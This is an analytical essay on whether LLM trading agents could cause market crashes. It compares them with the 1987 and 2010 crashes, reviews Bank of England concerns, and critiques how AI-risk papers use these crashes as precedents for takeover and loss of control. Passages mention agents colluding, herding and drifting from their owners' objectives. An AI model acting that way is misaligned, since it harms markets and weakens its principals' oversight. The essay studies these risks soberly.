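Unlike a program that responds only to prices, a language model can check the news. If prices fall 5% and nothing has happened to the companies, an agent that recognises this could buy, which would be negative feedback. That would correct the mistake that makes crashes so severe in Gennotte and Leland's model.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which agents using three different language models traded an asset after seeing a signal of its fair value. When the accompanying market commentary was neutral, every trade the agents made was towards fair value. Prices stayed closer to fair value than in a market of random traders, whatever share of the market the language models had.

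The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all stating that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. Prices were further from fair value than with random traders alone. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but these agents all made the same mistake, so adding more of them did not help.

The favourable result also relies on the fair-value signal. Investors in October 1987 had no such signal and disagreed about what shares were worth. Without one, language models may be more inclined to follow trends. Kohli cites 2024 research by Chen and colleagues, which found that language models' forecasts of share returns extrapolate from recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do. Wang and Saxena's three models also failed the simplest test of checking the news, as all three sold on a false headline.

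Variety among agents could reduce these shared mistakes, but using models from different companies may not add much variety. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and another in which more capable models behaved more alike. Differences in agents' goals seem more promising. A market with value investors, arbitrageurs and well-paid market makers contains agents that buy when prices fall, even if they all use the same language model.

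### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has become more concerned about trading agents over the past year. In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. Breeden rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could deepen falls in a stressed market, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

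In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the ones their owners had set. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. She listed several questions for this work:

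- Are markets that use AI agents resilient enough?
- Could agents' objectives include public policy goals as well as profit?
- Do markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse?

Breeden presented these as subjects for study and did not propose a specific rule. But she said the Bank's existing rules had not been designed for autonomous agents and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described her remarks as a possible shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

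Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, 2026). He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and interactions among them.

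The research most strongly supports testing agents together, which Hall had already recommended in 2024, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. Whether Aldridge's learning agents became trend followers depended on what the other agents were doing, and Wang and Saxena's crashes required hundreds of agents. A firm that tests only its own agent would miss both effects.

A kill switch for the whole market would be harder to design. Someone would have to identify which orders came from AI agents and decide quickly whether they were causing the fall or slowing it. Individual firms could start with their own switches, but Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a kill switch for their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

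## What do the crashes show about harm that no participant intended?

Writers on AI risk often cite the crash of May 2010 as serious harm that nobody wanted. Their reasoning, which also applies to October 1987, has four steps:

1. Each trading rule did roughly what its owner wanted.
2. The rules affected one another, because each program's trades changed the prices, volumes and data that other programs responded to.
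3. Together they produced a result that nobody sought.
4. Severe harm therefore does not require an agent that pursues it.

One good example is enough to show that participants can together cause harm that none of them intended. This is unsurprising, since traffic jams show the same thing. A stronger conclusion, which matters more for AI, is that checking each agent separately and finding no faults or bad aims does not show that a group of them is safe. That conclusion depends on the first two steps of the argument as well as the third.

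### Did the rules do what their owners wanted?

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) attributes the 2010 crash partly to interactions among algorithms that were each "individually working as intended". That is true if "intended" means "programmed". The Sell Algorithm followed its volume target and completed the sale. But its owner presumably also wanted a reasonable price and did not get one. Firms that had posted stub quotes bought shares they never meant to buy.

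In 1987, portfolio insurers sold much less than their formulas called for, and not every client stayed above the promised minimum. New York's electronic order system also broke down that year. In 2010, the New York exchange's public price data for several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average, according to Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*. So the first step holds only in a weaker form: most programs followed their instructions, but the instructions did not suit the conditions.

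Better programs would fix only part of this problem. A minimum price would have stopped the Sell Algorithm partway through the fall, but a portfolio insurer cannot refuse to sell at low prices without giving up the protection its clients paid for. Some of the behaviour that deepened the 2010 crash was sensible caution, such as pausing when data feeds did not match. Stop-loss orders are a sensible precaution too, but Min and Borch point out that they stay hidden until the price triggers them, so no firm can allow for everyone else's when it sets its own.

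### How much harm came from the interaction?

The links between the trading rules are well documented, but it is less clear how strong they were. The evidence of their strength is better for 2010, when prices rebounded within half an hour without any good news to explain the rise. For 1987, estimates of how much of the fall came from portfolio insurers' sales differ widely.

The 1987 crash did more lasting damage than the 2010 crash. Share prices stayed low, and a failed payment could have brought down a clearinghouse. The evidence of interaction among trading strategies is clearer for the 2010 crash, which weakens the case for calling the harm from interaction severe.

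### Three claims about intention

People who say that nobody intended the crashes may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | October 1987 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No one aimed at a crash | True, as far as anyone knows | True, as far as anyone knows |
| No one had a consistent goal | False | False |
| No one foresaw the danger | False | Partly true |

Bookstaber, who helped to popularise portfolio insurance, calls the shortage of buyers in 1987 an "unintended by-product" of the strategy. Traders who sold ahead of the insurers wanted prices to fall so that they could buy back cheaply, but they had little reason to want a fall that might bankrupt the clearinghouse that owed them money. Even Navinder Sarao, who admitted deceiving other traders, was not accused of meaning to cause a crash.

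The participants had clear, steady goals. Insurers wanted to protect a minimum value, arbitrageurs wanted to profit from price gaps, and high-frequency traders wanted to profit without holding many contracts. The crashes therefore show what can happen when agents with clear goals have no goal in common, but they reveal little about agents whose goals are confused or keep changing.

Bookstaber gives an example from the morning of 19 October 1987. The specialist in IBM shares had too many sellers, so he cut the price to attract buyers. A fund manager in Boston wanted more IBM shares and would have bought if the price had dropped by half a point or a point. But he was away from his desk, and by the time he returned the price had fallen so far that he hesitated. His director then asked the fund's managers not to trade until they had all met. Each of them acted reasonably, but the specialist's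 price cuts discouraged a buyer he was trying to attract.

Some people saw the danger before the 1987 crash. Leland had told Congress that July how much portfolio insurers might have to sell in a single day, and some institutions knew enough to sell before them. Nobody is known to have predicted the crash of May 2010, but the Chicago exchange had built Stop Logic because it expected stop-loss orders to trigger one another.

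*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns that AI agents, each doing what it is meant to do, could cause the equivalent of a flash crash outside finance, in ways that nobody could predict. Better information should help prevent harm that comes from ignorance, but warnings alone would not have been enough in 1987. Traders who understood the insurers' plans could profit by selling first, and anyone who held back to protect the market would have left that profit to others.

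### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that two features make a system prone to major accidents:

- **Complex interactions:** parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
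- **Tight coupling:** each part's output feeds directly into the next, with little slack and little time to intervene.

Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because the system's structure makes them likely sooner or later, even if they are rare. He thought safety measures could make things worse by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

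In *Fighting Demons*, his 2007 testimony to Congress, Bookstaber (2008) applied the same two ideas, complexity and tight coupling, to finance. He blamed complexity mainly on derivatives, contracts such as futures and options whose value depends on something else, because they create unexpected links between markets. He attributed tight coupling to trading that responds mechanically to prices, such as portfolio insurance, but thought borrowed money was a more common cause. When a fund's collateral loses value, its lenders make it sell assets, which lowers prices and reduces the value of the collateral again. If the fund cannot sell its troubled assets, it sells healthy ones, which spreads the trouble to markets unrelated to the original loss.

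Each firm gains from borrowing more or inventing a new product, while much of the added risk falls on others. Bookstaber therefore wanted to limit both rather than add safety rules, which might only add complexity. He also wanted regulators to be able to interrupt a crisis. He said circuit breakers had stopped the 1987 decline, but US exchanges adopted them only a year later, and share prices fell again after Chicago's improvised halt ended.

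Bookstaber's account of the 1987 crash shows that the relative speed of buyers and sellers matters, as well as the time available to intervene. Portfolio insurers could sell futures at once, while many stock investors needed hours or days to decide to buy. He argues that prices would have fallen less if the sellers could have waited.

Min and Borch, who drew on 189 interviews with people in the industry, think the 2010 crash fits Perrow's theory. They compare his theory with a more hopeful one, based on organisations such as aircraft carriers that do dangerous work for years with few accidents. These organisations look for small failures, report them and learn from them.

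In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital, a London trading firm, used to monitor its trading programs near Chicago. The programs could still trade, but staff shut them down within half an hour because they could no longer watch them closely. At Knight Capital in 2012, by contrast, old code that should have been inactive sent millions of mistaken orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

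Tyler Capital's caution protected the firm but would not necessarily protect a market. In 2010, the E-mini reached its low less than 14 minutes after the Sell Algorithm started, so a half-hour response would have come too late. A faster response could have done harm, because each market maker that withdraws leaves fewer buyers. Min and Borch therefore suggest stronger obligations on market makers to keep trading in turbulent periods. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires its derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day.

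Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, denied that complexity and coupling, the factors his own theory emphasizes, had caused the 2008 financial crisis. He blamed financial leaders who knew the risks they were imposing on their clients and the public. In his view, complexity only made deception easier and the consequences worse. The 1987 crash poses a similar difficulty for the theory, because the traders who sold ahead of insurers profited from a danger they understood. The 2010 crash fits the theory better, although people had chosen the market's rules, including the one that allowed stub quotes.

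The theory also cannot explain why a crash happens on one day and not another, although it helps to identify vulnerable systems. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* points out that complexity and coupling are lasting conditions, which need some event to produce an accident. In a market, that event could be a large order or a piece of bad news. The US market was just as complex and tightly coupled on 9 August 2011, a similarly busy day, but it did not crash.

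### How writers on AI risk use the crashes

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the 2010 crash as an example of a feedback loop that ran faster than people could react. They say high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They expect more such instability as fast AI agents spread, because competition rewards firms whose agents act faster than their human supervisors.

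The May 2010 crash is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about learning. Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents with fixed strategies from agents that adapt to one another, and worry especially about the adaptive kind. The Sell Algorithm, the best-documented program in the crash, followed a fixed rule. The crash therefore shows that dangerous loops can form without learning, but not whether learning makes them more likely. The evidence on that question comes mainly from models and simulations.

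In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) looks for a historical precedent for each of six dangers. For a sudden AI takeover, Chin chooses the 1973 military coup in Chile, whose leaders intended the result. Chin uses the 2010 crash as the precedent for gradual loss of control, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one event causes a catastrophe. Automated trading had spread for years before the market collapsed within minutes.

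That comparison supports one part of Chin's scenario, that slow adoption can create the conditions for a sudden failure. But in the full scenario, AI replaces human workers, who then cannot afford basic necessities and lose their independence. Nothing in the crash corresponds to those steps. Chin acknowledges that the crash killed no one and did not reduce human autonomy, and people were back in control of the market within the hour.

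Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible. They use the 2010 crash to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, in which no person or company is primarily to blame. That description fits the crash fairly well. The mutual fund group started a large sale, high-frequency traders resold contracts, market makers left and exchanges allowed stub quotes. Removing any one of these might have made the crash milder, but no participant controlled the whole outcome.

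An earlier essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), makes the stronger claim that some processes tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant, for example, still gets there if the leader changes or someone wanders off for a while. In the essay's main story, automated companies compete to produce more until they use up resources that people need to live. If one company slows down to protect people, its rivals overtake it.

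Critch's essay does not mention the 2010 crash, which does not fit its idea of a robust process well. Such a process should survive a small interruption, but the E-mini stopped falling after a five-second pause, and the crash might not have happened without one seller's order. The spread of the trading strategies is a better example. If Leland O'Brien Rubinstein had stopped selling portfolio insurance, J. P. Morgan and its other competitors could have served its clients. Similarly, a high-frequency trader that slowed down would have lost business to faster firms.

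Neither crash can explain why the automated companies in the story would stop benefiting their owners if each company's AI faithfully served those owners. Critch and Russell, who retell the story, suggest that competition would lead people to hand over control gradually, because automated companies would prefer to deal with one another. Investors in 1987 and 2010 had given up some control for cheap or fast trading, but they could still stop using the programs.

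### Limits of the comparison

In 2010, the exchange could stop trading in the E-mini because all of it went through the exchange's computers. Many AI agents working for different companies would have no such central point of control. A company that supplies the language model behind many of them could cut them off, but that would also interrupt useful work, including any agents' efforts to contain the damage.

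Exchanges could also cancel trades after the 2010 crash, because shares and cash are entries in a record that they can correct. They cancelled only the most extreme trades. Critch and Russell warn that such a reversal may not always be possible. Critch's essay imagines a "flash war", in which a faulty detection system sets off automatic retaliation between two countries, causing deaths that nobody could reverse.

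In 1987, the Federal Reserve helped from outside the market by supplying cash and urging banks to keep lending. No institution could create electricity for a failing power grid the way a central bank can create its own currency. An emergency reserve could serve a similar purpose, but someone would have to build and pay for it before the failure.

The quick recovery in 2010 suggests that the harm was smaller than the usual figure of $1 trillion. Most of that figure was a brief fall in the market value of shares that nobody sold. When someone sold shares at a very low price that soon recovered, the buyer gained what the seller lost. The crash was unfair to many sellers, but it did not destroy $1 trillion of goods or productive capacity.

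One reply is that the argument is about how harm arises, whatever its size in 2010, and that the same kind of interaction could do more damage in a system where losses are physical or permanent. That is reasonable, but estimating that damage requires evidence about the other system, such as how quickly its failures spread and whether anyone can repair them.

The crashes also do not show how often such harm occurs. Min and Borch cite estimates of about 14 very small flash crashes on an average trading day, while crashes on the scale of 2010 are rare. On most days, traders who share no goal still trade at sensible prices. They can also end a crash without a common plan, as companies did on 20 October 1987 by separately deciding to buy back their own shares.
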